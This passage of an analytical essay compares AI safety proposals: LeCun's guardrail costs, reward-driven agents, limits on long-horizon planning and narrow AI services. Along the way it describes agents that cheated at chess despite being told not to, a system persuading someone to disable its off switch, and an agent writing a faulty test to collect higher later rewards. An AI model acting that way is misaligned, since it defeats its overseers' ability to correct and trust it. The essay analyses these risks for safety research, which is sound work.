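People often reply that developers can fix these problems as they find them. In the comments on his post about Silver and Sutton, Byrnes partly agrees. He expects developers to keep correcting obvious faults, such as flagrant lying, by changing the training. He also points out that new situations do not stay unfamiliar for long to an agent that never stops learning. He makes exceptions for actions that people cannot undo and situations that the agent deliberately avoids.

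He distinguishes these agents from today's language models, whose tendencies come mostly from human text and partly from reinforcement learning. The agents that he, Silver and Sutton have in mind would get nearly all their tendencies from the reward, so there would be little human-like behavior to counteract a mistake in it.

The operating record partly supports both sides. BCOOLER's developers found contradictory limits and faulty predictions, and corrected them within a few months, much as Silver and Sutton would expect. But a cooling plant gives frequent readings, and a slightly warm building does no lasting harm. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones went uncorrected for years because ordinary games rarely exposed it. Silver and Sutton's proposal is most likely to work where people see failures early and the failures do little harm, and Byrnes's objection is strongest where failures stay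 hidden or do serious damage.

### Guardrails inside the planner

LeCun's proposed planner would choose its actions by minimizing a cost, with one part for the task and others, called guardrail objectives, for harms it should avoid. In a 2022 position paper, he separated a fixed cost that programmers write from a learned critic that estimates later costs. The program could improve its model and its critic but could not rewrite the fixed cost. The proposal does not depend on users correcting a reward over time.

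Suppose a robot has to carry a tray across a room with a person in it. It counts each second as one point of task cost and multiplies the predicted chance of hitting the person by 1,000 to get the guardrail cost.

| Plan | Seconds | Predicted chance of hitting the person | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight across | 10 | 2% | 20 | 30 |
| Go around | 16 | 0.1% | 1 | 17 |
| Wait for the person to leave | 40 | 0% | 0 | 40 |

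The robot goes around. It makes this calculation every time it acts, so the guardrail does not depend on the robot having learned to behave safely. This is what LeCun means by safety through design instead of fine-tuning. It is an advantage over language models, some of which cheated at chess even when the prompt forbade it.

However, the guardrail depends on the numbers that go into it. If the programmers multiply the chance of a collision by 100 instead of 1,000, going straight across gets a total penalty of 12 and going around gets 16.1, so the robot goes straight. A strict limit would avoid this problem by rejecting any plan with more than, say, a 0.5% chance of a collision. AMI Labs' phrase "subject to safety guardrails" may mean such a limit, but the company's website doesn't explain how the guardrails will work.

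A strict limit does not help if the model is wrong. If the model estimates a 0.2% chance of collision on the direct route when the real chance is 2%, that route passes the limit and ranks first. More search can make this worse. Suppose the model mistakes 1% of dangerous plans for safe ones. About one will look safe if the planner considers 100 dangerous plans, and about 1,000 will if it considers 100,000. The planner will pick one of these if it is quicker than every plan that really is safe. Bengio and colleagues warn about such plans, which they call "false treasures".

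The cost function can also leave something out. A guardrail against hitting people with the robot's arm might not cover hitting them with the tray. Even a well-written guardrail needs a way to recognize a person in the model's abstract summary of the scene, which probably requires another learned network. AMI Labs' practice of ignoring unpredictable details could also cause trouble, because a child's hand reaching for a chess piece is hard to predict but matters a great deal. The company would have to make sure its models keep such details.

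A guardrail that protects the off switch would be harder to write. A penalty for touching the switch does not apply if the system persuades someone else to disable it. Penalizing any future in which the switch no longer works covers every method, but only if the model predicts how each method would affect the switch.

Byrnes criticized LeCun's 2022 proposal before replying to Silver and Sutton. Guardrails can still be useful. BCOOLER successfully used a similar test for unsafe settings, along with independent safety checks and a backup controller. An industrial system from AMI Labs would need the same kind of protection. A household robot would be harder to protect this way because it might meet many kinds of danger and have no safe default to return to.

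### Whether long plans are worth much

A planner with a faulty objective would be less dangerous if long plans gave it little advantage over people. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the advantage will probably be small. They think the real world is too unpredictable for the kind of deep planning that wins at chess, though they expect AI to surpass people in fields such as engineering and hacking.

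Suppose a small error in a weather forecast doubles every day. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times as precisely makes the forecast useful for only about ten more days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. In chess, each move has an exactly known effect on the board, so searching deeper continues to help for longer.

They also argue from the way companies choose leaders. In data on Swedish men, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees had an average cognitive score of 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors, but earned three times as much. If processing information were the key to long-term decisions, they write, companies would pick their leaders from the top of the scale. This is fairly weak evidence about superhuman AI, because companies can only choose among people, and differences between people are a poor guide to what a mind far outside the human range could do.

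Barak and Edelman conclude that people using AI for short tasks could hold their own against an AI with long-term goals. They think a loss of control would require long-term AIs to be far more useful than short-term ones in several important fields. They acknowledge in a footnote that chess gives some reason for doubt. Teams of a person and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. Barak and Edelman would reply that business and politics are less predictable than chess. A reader also objects, in a comment below the essay, that an AI would need to find only one long-range strategy that works.

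Training on long tasks is also harder. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a program gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. Game programs avoid this problem partly because they have few legal moves and can return to an earlier position to try a different one, which people cannot do in the real world.

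Dreamer 4 weakens this part of the argument. Inside a learned model, a program can return to the same moment any number of times, even if the real environment doesn't allow it. Ineffable's simulated worlds may have the same advantage. But Dreamer 4's low success rate at collecting diamonds suggests that long tasks remain difficult even with this advantage, and a program that learns in an inaccurate model may fail outside it.

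Barak and Edelman's most useful point for control is that when developers reward each task separately, training doesn't favor sacrificing one task to score higher on later ones. They imagine a program that writes software and the tests for its own later work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score once, and then collect high scores on everything that follows. Separate rewards also protect chess engines from this problem, since they gain nothing by losing one game to win the next. Silver and Sutton want to reward success over a long stream of experience, so their agents would lack this protection.

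Even if Barak and Edelman are right about long plans, a system can resist control in a short one. In the off-switch calculation, disabling the switch was worthwhile within a single game of chess. The agents that cheated against Stockfish needed only a few commands to do it. An unpredictable world might prevent an AI from carrying out a decade-long plan to take power, but it would not reliably prevent smaller failures of control.

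### Keeping systems narrow

Barak and Edelman recommend building powerful AI that works only on short tasks, and using some of it to monitor other AI. Eric Drexler made a broader case for this approach in a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that people can get the benefits of superintelligent AI from a large collection of services, each with a limited task, budget of resources and amount of time. In designing a bridge, for example, one service could propose designs, another could test their strength and a third could estimate the cost. A person would choose among the results. New services could even help develop further services, without any of them having long-term goals of its own.

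The operating record is much stronger evidence for the safety of the specialized services Drexler proposes than for the safety of a general planner. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each did one job and produced a result that people could inspect. Their good record supports building more systems like them, although combining many services could create problems that no single service has.

The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that people will keep AI within such limits. In a 2016 essay, he argues that useful tools face pressure to become agents, for two reasons. An agent that acts by itself is faster and cheaper than a tool that waits for a person to approve each step, so businesses that use agents will outcompete those that don't. Agents may also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

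The cooling of Google's data centers is an example of the first reason. In 2016 a system from DeepMind and Google recommended settings, and human operators decided whether to use them. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 a new version controlled the cooling directly while operators watched over it.

But although this change removed a person from each decision, the system could still adjust only cooling equipment, and operators could still take over. The example supports Branwen's claim that people will hand over decisions, but it also shows that they can do so while keeping other limits. His second reason is a bigger problem for Drexler, because a system that collects its own data and runs its own experiments needs more freedom to act. The science agent that Silver and Sutton describe would have that freedom, since it could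 run simulations and operate laboratory equipment for long periods.

If there is commercial pressure to remove limits, AI companies' funders and suppliers could press them to keep those limits. A UK government fund, Sovereign AI (2026), has invested in Ineffable and offers it access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. The fund could make that support depend on keeping the superlearner in simulation until outsiders have tested whether it interferes with its off switch. The fund mentioned no such condition in its announcement.
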